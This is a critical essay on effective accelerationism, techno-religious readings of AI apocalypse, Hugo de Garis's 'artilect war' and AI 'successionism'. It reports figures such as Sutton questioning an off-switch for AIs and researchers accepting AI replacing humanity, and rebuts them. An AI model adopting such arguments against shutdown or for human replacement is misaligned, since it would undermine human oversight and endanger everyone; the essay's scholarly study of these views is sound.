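Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began among people who met in audio discussions on Twitter. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates its public launch to a May 2022 tweet by "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript on the website diyhpl.us, Verdon recalls that the group bonded over mocking AI safety researchers and effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI. Physics also seems to have had a personal meaning for the group. One speaker in the transcript had been sliding into nihilism at the thought that the universe will eventually run down, but escaped it through the idea that life has a direction.

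Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, set out that idea in a list of short points. They start from the work of the physicist Jeremy England on how lifeless matter might organise itself. Part of the background is a theorem about how likely a process is to run backwards:

probability of a process / probability of its exact reverse = e^σ

Here σ is the entropy the process produces (roughly, how much usable energy it turns into waste heat), in units of Boltzmann's constant. If σ is 10, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. England proposed that matter with a steady supply of energy can drift into arrangements that absorb and release a lot of it, because such changes are hard to undo. He called this "dissipative adaptation".

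Beff Jezos and bayeslord then argue that the universe favours matter that captures more energy, and so favours living things that copy themselves, and then intelligence, which helps them find resources. They describe companies and states as larger organisms competing for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to whichever of them is most useful. In a note, they credit Land with the point about capitalism. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed up the growth of civilisation, eventually beyond the solar system.

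The physics supports much less than this. The theorem compares a process with its own reverse and does not rank all possible futures by how much energy they use. A forest fire turns stored energy into heat much faster than a library does, so faster energy use is not a sign of a more advanced civilisation. The list also changes what the universe supposedly favours, from systems that convert energy into entropy to civilisations that convert energy into "utility". Utility sounds worth having in a way that entropy does not, but the theorem is only about entropy.

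They also argue against regulation by drawing on the biologist Ronald Fisher, who showed that natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate proportional to the variation in fitness within it. They infer that a society should allow as many experiments as possible, and that planners who suppress variety slow its adaptation. This argument is quite persuasive for ordinary products, as is their point that officials cannot model an economy well enough to steer it. But selection works by eliminating failures, and a market can benefit from losing bad companies because the others carry on. Selection could not correct a failed AI experiment that destroyed the whole population, because nothing would be left to select from.

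### From "is" to "ought"

Even if the physics were right, it would not follow that anyone should help the process along. The philosopher David Hume pointed out that writers often move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining the change. E/acc needs a further premise about what is good to get from "the universe favours systems that capture more energy" to "we should speed this up".

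One candidate is that whatever the universe favours is good. A commenter on the Notes gave a counterexample in which a doctor declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return nutrients to the ecosystem. Her death would be natural, but no one would accept that as a reason to allow it.

In *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, a participant says that supporters who hear this objection switch to arguing that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. But if the outcome is certain, no movement is needed to bring it about. If people can delay or change it, then it is not certain, and supporters need a reason to think it desirable. Marx had an answer, since he thought the revolution would free the workers and that hastening it would spare them years of waiting. A supporter of e/acc could make a similar argument about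 AI, but it would rest on AI's benefits and would not need thermodynamics.

A better candidate is the premise that the universe is worth more with more consciousness in it. A commenter in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, reports that Verdon holds this view, and that it is why he does not expect or want AI to kill everyone. Many people would agree with the premise, which leaves the factual question of whether building AI as fast as possible will produce more conscious life. The Notes dismiss the fear that unconscious machines might take over, arguing that conscious ones would have an evolutionary advantage. They offer no evidence for this, and nobody has shown that intelligence needs consciousness to compete.

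### Andreessen's manifesto

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought these ideas to a much larger audience. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) writes that growth comes from technology, that free markets are the best way to develop it, and that more technology can solve any material problem. He embraces "accelerationism" by name and lists Beff Jezos, bayeslord and Land among his "patron saints".

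Andreessen mainly takes a phrase from Land, the "techno-capital machine", and reverses its meaning. In Land's account, humanity is the machine's temporary host. Andreessen insists that the machine "serves us" and may be the most pro-human thing there is, and he looks forward to a human population of 50 billion or more. The Notes, by contrast, profess no particular loyalty to biological life and look forward to minds in other materials. Some in e/acc therefore approve of AI as humanity's successor, but one can be an accelerationist without holding that view.

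Andreessen says he believes in "not Utopia, but also not Apocalypse". Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, disputes the claim about utopia, understandably, since Andreessen proposes to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity". His rejection of apocalypse seems sincere. He lists "existential risk", along with "sustainability" and "tech ethics", among the names for what he calls a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation against technology.

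Andreessen's most serious argument is that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and much else, so slowing it down would let people die. He calls such deaths "a form of murder". They have to be weighed against whatever danger the delay removes. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year, so that a one-year delay would lead to a million deaths. If the delay reduced the chance that AI kills all of the roughly eight billion people alive by more than 1 in 8,000, it would save more lives on average than it lost. Andreessen's conclusion therefore requires either that the danger is extremely small or that a delay would do almost nothing about it. Either could be true, but in the manifesto he treats the danger as a symptom of demoralisation and doesn't estimate it.

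### Whether e/acc expects a catastrophe

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) mostly does not treat catastrophe as a necessary step towards a better future. Its supporters trust markets to produce AI that people want, and they think the present is good and about to get better. *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), by the blogger Xenogothic, who came out of the same circles as Nick Land's old colleagues, describes this outlook as embarrassing because it removes the revolutionary feeling from accelerationism altogether.

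The catastrophe that e/acc supporters fear is stagnation. Beff Jezos and bayeslord call a civilisation held in its current state "a recipe for catastrophic failure", and Andreessen writes that without growth societies decline into infighting, collapse and death. This is closer to avertive apocalypticism, in which the right response can still prevent the disaster, than to the catastrophic pattern. In the threshold model, believing that a stagnant society is already dying lowers the value of the present, which could make a gamble on AI look more attractive. But e/acc supporters favour the gamble mainly because they judge it to be safe. They differ from AI safety researchers mainly in how dangerous they think AI is, and if someone thinks AI will almost certainly not kill anyone, their support for it doesn't show how many deaths they would tolerate.

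Most Silicon Valley accelerationists do not expect a catastrophe, which is somewhat reassuring about their motives but not about the result. Mao's planners did not expect the Great Leap Forward to cause a famine either. People who dismiss the possibility of catastrophe have no reason to take precautions, whereas those who accept one for the sake of a better world have at least thought about it. Posthumanist accelerationists are the exception, because they can regard the end of humanity as a success. To that extent, they share Land's conclusion as well as his vocabulary.

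### Political influence

Several prominent investors, including Andreessen and Garry Tan, adopted the e/acc label in 2022 and 2023. Lê writes that figures close to the movement helped return Donald Trump to power in the 2024 election through donations and constant posting. In office, Trump announced Stargate, a venture in which OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX aim to invest up to $500 billion in AI by 2029. He also proposed using executive orders and emergency declarations to speed up technological projects. Sobchak describes Andreessen as an official adviser to the White House. Lyddon's *Notes towards an accelerationist theology* cites a *Financial Times* article that named Land as a key intellectual influence on the new administration.

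Land is less sure of his influence in the technology industry. When Compact asked how much he had, he said he had "no idea" and was not in regular contact with anyone in the industry. He also said that Trump's return had been a shock and that he couldn't claim it as a fulfilled prophecy.

In Lê's judgement, e/acc had by June 2026 become one of the two meanings most people attach to accelerationism. This shows that e/acc is well known, but whether it changed any policy is harder to establish. The companies behind Stargate stood to profit from the project, so they had reason to want it without e/acc's theory about entropy. Andreessen had reasons besides e/acc for supporting Trump, including President Biden's proposed minimum income tax on billionaires, according to the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. His firm also invests in technology companies that would gain from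 lighter regulation. Someone with those interests but no belief in e/acc might have donated the same money and asked for the same policies.

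## The Singularity and the claim that AI repeats a religious story

Several scholars argue that e/acc supporters and the AI safety researchers they mock both retell the story of the apocalypse, with a machine in place of God. Their main example is the Singularity, the moment when machines become more intelligent than people and begin to improve so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the term in a 1993 paper. He expected superhuman machines within thirty years and thought they would make the future as unpredictable as the centre of a black hole is to physicists. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who made the idea famous, expects it to happen in 2045.

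Some of these scholars use the likeness to explain why such forecasts appeal to people. Others use it to argue the much bolder claim that governments need not worry much about AI catastrophe.

### Technology as salvation

In *The Religion of Technology*, the historian David Noble traced the link between machines and salvation to the Middle Ages. He argued that Christian thinkers came to see the practical arts as a way to regain the perfection Adam had lost, and that the same hope survives in space travel, genetic engineering and AI research. Francis Bacon, one of his central figures, wrote in 1620 that the arts and sciences could partly repair humanity's loss of power over nature at the Fall. Hughes calls the book "somewhat overwrought". Noble shows that people have often hoped for salvation through technology, but an AI researcher today may only want to cure a disease or earn a good salary.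 The repair Bacon hoped for was also gradual and did not require a collapse.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a more specific comparison. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of humans so that they can live there in purified bodies. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) finds all three in the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

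Moravec and Kurzweil are alienated from the human body, in which people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of death. Their new world is cyberspace, and people will enter it by "uploading", which means copying the pattern of a brain into a computer. Both men think someone remains the same person if this pattern is preserved, so a good enough copy would be that person. For the same reason, they expect future computers to resurrect the dead by simulating them. In Geraci's reading, evolution takes the place of God's plan, because both men think it leads inevitably to superhuman machines, which will spread through the universe and turn it into one enormous mind.

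Kurzweil is open about the likeness to religion. He has called this work a "spiritual quest", and *The Singularity Is Near* includes a joke picture of him holding a sign with the book's title, like a street prophet. Hughes reports that most believers in the Singularity angrily reject the comparison and say they are only extrapolating from evidence.

Geraci uses Japan to show that religion influences how a society imagines robots. Shinto finds sacred power in natural and manufactured objects, and when Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals for them. Popular Japanese books on robotics do not promise an escape from the body. The contrast gives this claim some support, but Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, and most of the Western evidence comes from two authors.

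Moravec's forecast contains more destruction than Kurzweil's. He expects robots to replace humanity, and warns that anyone who stays too long on "slow Earth" may be eaten by faster minds that want the raw materials. But he expects a comfortable period first, in which robots do the work. The danger comes after the new world has begun and threatens those who fail to join it, so the old world doesn't have to collapse before the new one can begin.

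### Six stages, applied to Kurzweil

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, divides the typical apocalyptic story into six stages. The table applies them to Kurzweil's forecast.

| Stage | In the typical story | In Kurzweil's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | People find the present badly flawed | Bodies limit what minds can learn, then die |
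| Prophecy | Someone foretells a great event and urges people to prepare | Exponential trends lead to the Singularity in 2045 |
| Tribulation | Hardship separates the worthy from the rest | No necessary hardship, though late adopters may miss out |
| Existential risk | Humanity comes close to destruction | Machines could destroy humanity, but probably won't |
| Intervention | A god or a breakthrough saves humanity | No rescue, because the trends simply continue |
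| Utopia | A perfected world begins | People merge with machines and live indefinitely |

The first two stages and the last fit well. Kurzweil's prophecy rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every eighteen months. At that rate, the number grows by a factor of 1,024 in fifteen years. Kurzweil finds similar trends in genetics and telecommunications, and says they have continued through wars, plagues and depressions. Critics reply that he leaves out technologies that stalled. The writer Kevin Kelly noticed that people who predict electronic immortality usually expect it within their own lifetimes, which suggests wishful thinking.

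The middle stages fit poorly. Hughes compares the Singularity to the Christian Rapture, because people who adopt life-extending technology early may live long enough to upload their minds while others are "left behind". That inequality would be cruel, but Kurzweil does not think anyone has to suffer for the Singularity to happen.

When Thelot applies the stages to AI in general, the beginning and end of the story come from optimists like Kurzweil, and the missing middle comes from people who fear AI. The tribulation is mass unemployment, the existential risk is a superintelligence that doesn't share human values, and the saviour is a researcher who solves the "alignment problem" of giving it those values. Some people hold both the hopes and the fears, but they think a disaster would prevent the utopia. Thelot writes that the cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival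 of paradise". This is true of Revelation, but in Thelot's own outline the researcher prevents the cataclysm, so the story is an example of avertive apocalypticism.

### Hope and despair

The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied both people who are hopeful about AI and people who fear it. She attended a British conference of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. One speaker urged the audience to work on "phasing out suffering", partly by redesigning people to be happier from birth. Singler asked whether the group's search for an ultimate good resembled theology, and members strongly denied that it did.

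Her example of despair comes from LessWrong. In 2010 a user called Roko argued there that a benevolent superintelligence might punish people who knew it was possible but didn't help build it, perhaps by tormenting simulated copies of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, banned the topic and said the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. A few members said it reminded them of the vengeful God they had heard about in Sunday school.

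Singler argues that the hope also grows out of anxiety, because hopeful people are unhappy with life as it is. She says both moods push people to act. Her evidence comes from a conference of about sixty people and one notorious episode, so it cannot show how common either mood is. Neither group thought a catastrophe had to come before a better world.

### Hugo de Garis and the artilect war

The Australian-born computer scientist Hugo de Garis comes much closer to a redemptive catastrophe narrative. He forecast that a war over whether to build godlike machines would kill billions of people, and he leaned towards building them. *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990) raised the moral problem. He wrote the essay in 1989, three years before he moved to Japan to build artificial brains, so his belief in the danger came before most of the work.

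In *The Artilect War*, a conference paper, de Garis calculates how powerful an "artilect" (his abbreviation of "artificial intellect") might be. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections that carry up to 10 signals a second, for a total of up to about 10¹⁶ signals a second. A computer the size of an asteroid that stored one bit on every atom could perform 10⁵² operations a second, 10³⁶ times as many. De Garis accepts that speed alone is not intelligence and that engineers would also have to learn from neuroscience how brains work. His argument requires only that machines be far more intelligent than people, so the exact figure matters little.

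De Garis expects humanity to divide into "Cosmists", who want to build artilects, and "Terrans", who fear that artilects would exterminate humanity as a pest. A third group, the "Cyborgs", would add computing power to their own brains, but the Terrans would hate them just as much. In *The Artilect War*, an early draft of his book, de Garis (2001) imagines how the conflict might start. Household robots become more intelligent every year until something goes badly wrong, such as a robot poisoning its owners. Governments ban further progress, and the Cosmists go into hiding, perhaps on an asteroid, where they pose as miners. The Terrans decide to kill the Cosmists before they can build artilects, reasoning that a few million deaths would save billions of people, but the Cosmists have foreseen this and have weapons ready.

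In Vice's *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, de Garis rejected the *Terminator* scenario of humans fighting machines because he thought people would become alarmed before the machines were intelligent enough to fight. He gets his predicted death toll by extending a trend from the Napoleonic Wars (1 million dead) through the First World War (20 million) and the Second World War (50 to 100 million). Three wars are too few to establish a trend, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War.

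De Garis gives two kinds of reasons why Cosmists would go ahead. The first is that it's inevitable, because people are curious, the robot industry would be enormously profitable, and neither the United States nor China could let the other get ahead. The second is that Cosmists think one artilect is worth a trillion trillion human beings, and that losing one species on one small planet matters little in a universe so large. Cosmism would also be a "scientist's religion" for people with religious impulses who can't believe in the traditional faiths.

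De Garis defends these values with a story about an alien who visits the Earth three billion years ago and alters its bacteria so that they can never evolve into larger organisms. There would be no animals, no people and no Beethoven's Ninth. Larger organisms have eaten countless bacteria, yet most people would call the alien's act a tragedy. De Garis thinks artilects might create things as far beyond us as the Ninth is beyond bacteria. But humans, unlike bacteria, have plans and families to lose, and the people judging the story exist only because bacteria did evolve into larger organisms. The argument also depends on artilects doing something worthwhile, which is uncertain if they aren't conscious.

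If Cosmists are right about an artilect's value, almost any gamble to build one is justified. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis (2001) raises the figure to a trillion trillion trillion (10³⁶) people. In the threshold model, a one-in-10²⁵ chance of creating an artilect would then be worth the lives of all eight billion people on Earth.

De Garis describes his own position in slightly different ways. In the draft of his book he writes, "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist", but adds that he isn't completely one. He says that he is publicly a Terran, because he is raising the alarm, and privately a Cosmist. In the shorter essay he says "I'm both". He then explains that human extinction would be less of a tragedy to him than artilects never being born, and admits that this "sounds monstrous, and it is, in human terms". The prospect of being remembered as the "father of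 gigadeath" horrified him, and he mentions that the Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz. He wanted the public to have the chance to stop the Cosmists. But he thought it too early to stop research in 2001, because robots would do useful work for decades before they became dangerous. He was still torn in a later interview with the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*

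De Garis's forecast has a contemptible present, a catastrophe, an heir and a glorious future. But the war does not help produce the artilects. The Terrans fight to stop the Cosmists from building them, and the Cosmists could build them in peace if nobody objected. Extinction is also a risk of building artilects, not a way to build them. De Garis dreads catastrophe but is willing to risk it. Some technologists today also accept that AI may replace humanity, though most of them do not forecast a war.

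It is hard to say how much these beliefs changed his conduct. He continued work that he thought might eventually help to kill billions of people, but he also loved the work and hoped to be remembered as the "father of the artificial brain". The work was not very dangerous, and like Posadas, he never had to make the choice he wrote about. His project in China had three million yuan and four years to build a brain from 15,000 small neural networks.

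De Garis often asked lecture audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extinction. He had expected about 10 per cent to say yes, but usually 40 to 60 per cent did. The voters had chosen to attend, had just heard him speak, and faced no consequences for their answers.

### How millennial beliefs bias judgements of risk

Hughes borrows three categories from Christian theology that differ in what humans must do to bring about the millennium. Premillennialists think that everything will get much worse before Christ returns and that humans cannot affect the timing, so they tend to be fatalists. Amillennialists think the millennium has already begun in some institution, such as the Church. Hughes's secular example is communists abroad who regarded Stalin's Soviet Union as a paradise, which made it easy to be complacent about its crimes. Postmillennialists think that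 people must build the kingdom themselves. This belief has inspired reforms such as the abolition of slavery, but it can also persuade a group that history depends on that group alone.

Hughes warns of four biases that can follow from such beliefs: utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, fatalism, and messianism (the conviction that particular people have a unique role in saving the world). He considers Kurzweil uniformly optimistic, and says that most believers in the Singularity treat technological progress as unstoppable. De Garis combined pessimism with fatalism when he wrote that he saw no way to avoid the war. All four biases lead people to underestimate what ordinary politics can do.

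Fear can make people exaggerate one danger and neglect another. Hughes argues that apocalyptic fears helped push the American government into spending heavily on defences against bioterrorism after September 2001, even though new infectious diseases were more likely to kill people. In 2005 Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a computer scientist who feared the technologies that Kurzweil welcomed, condemned the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome. Publication may have been dangerous, but a year later American government scientists had used the genome to develop a vaccine against that strain.

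But an apocalyptic fear can also be useful. In the late 1990s, engineers warned that old software would fail on 1 January 2000 because it stored years as two digits. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new equipment, and the day passed with few serious failures. No one could tell from that outcome alone whether the warning had been false or people had heeded it. Many analysts credit the repairs, though whether they had to cost so much is still disputed.

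Hughes accepts that extreme expectations can be reasonable, and says that fear during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was entirely warranted. The four biases are therefore a useful list of mistakes to check for, but only evidence about the danger can show whether someone has made one.

### Whether the likeness discredits warnings about AI

Thelot concludes from the similarities that warnings about AI are "of less concern in the making of policy", but the similarities alone cannot support this. Hughes distinguishes fear of nuclear war, which is a real possibility, from fear of a supernatural event. Geraci thinks the religious influence matters whether or not the forecasts are plausible.

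Thelot's better argument is a list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses, none of which happened. The list is a good reason to be wary of anyone who names a date. But most of the predictions came from religious traditions, and we can infer little from their failure about how a particular machine will behave. Also, nobody would be left to add a correct prediction of human extinction to such a list.

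The record of AI forecasts is more relevant. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s promised much more than they delivered, and Vinge's thirty-year deadline passed in 2023 without a Singularity. Sceptics have also been badly wrong. Geraci describes a 2008 report in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, in which nearly all the contributors thought that a computer equal to the human brain was centuries away at the earliest. AI's progress since then makes that estimate look far too cautious, so forecasters who don't sound like prophets can be wrong too.

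The template is also loose enough to fit dangers that nobody disputes. Thelot's secular example of the fifth stage is scientists discovering at the last second how to divert an asteroid. If that counts, so does almost any story in which people overcome a serious threat, including one in which a new vaccine ends an epidemic.

Many people who warn about AI also promise nothing good after the catastrophe. Hughes observes that the idea of history ending with no millennium to follow became popular only in more secular times, and that nuclear weapons and other threats have since added to it. People who think AI may kill everyone and that nothing good would follow do not hold a redemptive catastrophe narrative, and their fear gives them a reason to tolerate less risk.

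The critics can reply that the religious form distorts policy even when a forecast is right. Geraci credits advocacy by Kurzweil and others, including Kurzweil's testimony to Congress, with doubling American spending on nanotechnology research. Nanotechnology also promised ordinary industrial benefits, so it is hard to know how much the idea of the Singularity contributed. Thelot argues that talk of a digital heaven distracts from people whom AI already harms, such as Black people whom facial recognition misidentifies. This is a fair complaint about priorities, but governments can deal with present harms and still take precautions against larger ones.

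### Who profits from the story

In *Conjuring the End*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz uses "techno-eschatology" for the mixture of technological forecasts with religious ideas about transcendence, judgement and salvation. She draws on Noble's history to argue that people who convincingly claim secret knowledge of the future gain power over others. In her view, effective altruism and e/acc are "two sides of the same quasi-spiritual coin", because each treats AI as the force that will decide humanity's fate. She also argues that when people believe AI will inevitably bring doom or salvation, the companies building it seem more valuable and other possible futures get less attention.

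One of her examples is an "Apocalypse Ball" that Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's investment firm, held in October 2024. Thiel argues elsewhere that the fear of catastrophe is the greater danger. The firm suggested in the invitation that guests who were not trying to destroy the world might not be trying hard enough. This was presumably a joke, and it is better evidence of the firm's taste in publicity than of the risks its partners would accept.

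*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains how such promises can keep investors interested for years. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined date, so no present failure can refute it. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that deep hype lets private companies present themselves as the guardians of humanity's future and democratic regulation as obsolete.

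This is a plausible account of why companies make grand promises, though the paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how much investment the promises attract. It explains warnings less well. A company may gain from sounding powerful enough to be dangerous, but sounding dangerous also invites regulation and lawsuits. Schwarz counts both doom and salvation as good for investors, so it is hard to see what a sincerely worried person could say about AI that would count against her theory. It helps to look at what the speaker asks for. An executive who says that AI is dangerous and that only a responsible company like their own should build it would profit from being believed. Someone who wants every company to stop is asking investors to give up their returns.

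## Technologists who would accept AI replacing humanity

De Garis was horrified by the extinction he was willing to risk. Some technologists now say, with much less anguish, that it would be acceptable or even good for AI to replace humanity. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2024) named this attitude "successionism", by which he meant expecting AI to lead to human extinction within our lifetimes and accepting that. Other writers apply the word more broadly to anyone who thinks AI should eventually inherit the future, even if people are still alive then.

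### Sutton, Page and Faggella

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, in March 2025. David Price interviewed him that year for a *Wall Street Journal* essay, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length. Sutton compared AIs to children, and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Price asked if he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA" and that most species go extinct eventually. He said "I think it would be OK" if people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

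Sutton's statement depends on a large "if". He did not say that people are holding the universe back, or that he hopes they will die out. The title of Landymore's article about the same essay, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, therefore goes well beyond what he said. Sutton also spoke openly to a newspaper, not secretly.

The evidence about Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, is second-hand. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a news report that Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" at Musk's birthday party in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life. In the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, Page argues that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that it would be wrong to restrain digital minds. (Slashdot dates the conversation to 2017, probably because the book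 came out that year.) The two accounts broadly agree, but Page doesn't explain in either what should happen to the people already alive. His opinion mattered more than most because he was running Google, which had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind the year before the party.

Dan Faggella, who researches the AI market, publicly argues for AI to succeed humanity and organises meetings about it. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The audience included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. The audience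 applauded loudly when he asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and have experiences better than any we can imagine.

Some of the guests were transhumanists, who wanted to keep a version of humanity going. A biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, though only a select group of people would survive. A researcher from a major AI company, by contrast, thought it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. "So on the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it." Samuel had agreed to name only the keynote speakers, so readers cannot check what either man does at work.

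### How many people hold the view

A figure of 5 to 10 per cent of AI developers circulates in online discussions, sometimes without a source. It most likely comes from Critch's 2024 post, in which he estimated that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10 per cent, feel okay with causing human extinction to serve other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably didn't deserve to survive.

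This is weak evidence for any particular number. Critch did not draw a sample, put the same question to everyone or publish a count. People who discuss extinction with a researcher who works on it may not be typical, and some may only have been trying out an argument. If he spoke to 300 people, his range would mean between 3 and 30 of them. His post is better evidence that more than two or three famous men hold the view. He also expects 1 to 10 per cent of all humans to tolerate an economy that gradually stops serving people, but this forecast is about the general population and isn't evidence of what AI developers think now.

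Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who works at Microsoft, told Price that such sentiments came up often when AI researchers talked at dinners and parties. He thought few people actually believed them, but that those few were "positioned in stations of great influence". Samuel writes that successionism is not a fringe view, but a meeting about succession attracts people interested in it, and Faggella thought he was in a tiny minority. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the symposium that AI should remain a tool, Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

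Samuel also lists investors who have praised effective accelerationism (e/acc) among the powerful people who have "come on board". That makes successionism look more popular than it is. One of them, Marc Andreessen, looks forward in his manifesto to 50 billion human beings, which is hard to reconcile with replacing them.

### The argument that value does not depend on biology

Successionists' main argument is about what makes a life matter. It runs roughly as follows:

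1. A life matters because of what is in it, such as happiness, friendship and understanding, and the material of the body makes no difference.
2. A machine could have a life like that.
3. A future full of machines could contain more of these lives, and better ones, than a future full of people.
4. So the world would be better if machines replaced people.
5. So people should let it happen.

The first step is fairly plausible. If a friend turned out to have silicon in place of neurons, but had felt everything you thought they felt, it would be odd to conclude that their suffering had never mattered. Utilitarians want as much well-being as possible. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, therefore argues that a consistent utilitarian has no reason in principle to prefer a future of biological humans to one of equally sentient AIs.

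Nobody knows whether the second step is true. A machine might do everything a person does and feel nothing, and a universe full of such machines would contain nothing of value by the successionists' own standard. Alexander points out that consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing resembling them. Machines that replaced us would be conscious if consciousness comes with any sufficiently intelligent way of processing information, but not if it depends on something peculiar to brains.

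The last step is the weakest, since a better outcome doesn't entitle anybody to bring it about by harming other people. People have a right to life, even if something more impressive could replace them. Alexander imagines that an alien fleet is on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth. The aliens are conscious, smarter than us, and have hopes and dreams. He thinks even Page would want humanity to fight back, and that this would be no more bigoted than it was racist for Native Americans to resist the colonists who were wiping them out.

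Successionists often present their view as the next stage in a moral history that has extended concern to other races and to animals. The comparison supports treating conscious AIs well, but the earlier reforms added people and animals to the group whose interests count without requiring that existing members be replaced.

Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, and that people are valuable to themselves. A successionist can reply that conscious AIs would be valuable to themselves too. This reply is a good answer to the claim that only humans matter, but it does not explain why the AIs' interest in existing should override everybody else's.

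### The argument that machines are our descendants

Before Sutton compared AIs to children, Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children" and found them less alarming for that reason. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2025), also quotes Sutton as saying that we guide and teach children but they grow into "their own beings". The argument is that every generation hands the world to the next, good parents do not try to control their children for ever, and AIs are the children of the whole species. Refusing to let AIs inherit the world would then be like a parent refusing to hand over the family business.

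The argument is right that descent need not be genetic. Adoptive parents love their children, and teachers can care deeply about what becomes of their students. But parents do not expect their children to kill them. Generations overlap, and the old die of age rather than to make room for the young. Being somebody's child also doesn't entitle a person to unlimited freedom as an adult. A society that couldn't restrain a violent adult would be a bad place to live, and the people who want an off switch for AI are mostly worried about violence or something like it.

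Parents also have a good idea of what to expect, because evolution gives human babies a capacity for affection, fear and guilt that parents build on. Engineers have to produce whatever corresponds to these in a machine, and cannot yet reliably check whether they have succeeded. The researcher who thought the human spirit would survive in AIs because they had been trained on so much human writing was relying on an even weaker form of descent, since people would not consider themselves to have survived just because a library of their writing had.

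Kulveit points out that most people want their own children to inherit the future, so the main ways to replace humanity with AI are force and trickery. Even if a company's AI is the intellectual child of a few thousand engineers, they have no right to leave it the inheritance of eight billion other people.

### The argument that succession is inevitable

Many successionists also argue that nobody can stop the process. They say that companies and countries that use more capable machines will outcompete those that don't, so somebody will build minds superior to ours, and those minds will end up in charge. In their view, people can either help this along or wait for others to do it.

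Competition does push in that direction, but the argument from "it will happen" to "we should help" fails for the same reason it does in e/acc. Everyone's death is inevitable, yet when and how they die still matters a great deal to them. A succession that takes ten thousand years, during which people gradually change themselves or decide to have fewer children, is very different from one that kills everybody in 2035.

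*Unpicking Extinction*, a survey of positions on the question, gives a reason to delay succession even if it's coming. Extinction cannot be undone, so a civilisation that delays it loses some time but keeps every other possibility open, including a later and better-planned succession.

Some successionists reply that delay is also dangerous. They argue that humanity will sooner or later discover cheap ways to destroy itself, with or without AI, and that a powerful AI would be better than people at surviving, so the realistic choice is between a future with AI and a future with no intelligence at all. This is their most interesting argument because it appeals to people who fear extinction. But it works only if human self-destruction is nearly certain and the surviving AI is a mind whose survival is worth something.

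### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, which is a world without people. The process could involve billions of violent deaths, or none if everybody freely chose not to have children. Some philosophers think only the process can be bad, because nobody would be left to suffer from the state. Others think the state is a further loss, since there would be no more happiness, art or science. A smaller group thinks the state would be an improvement, because life contains so much suffering or because people do so much damage to other species, though nearly all of them reject killing people to bring it about.

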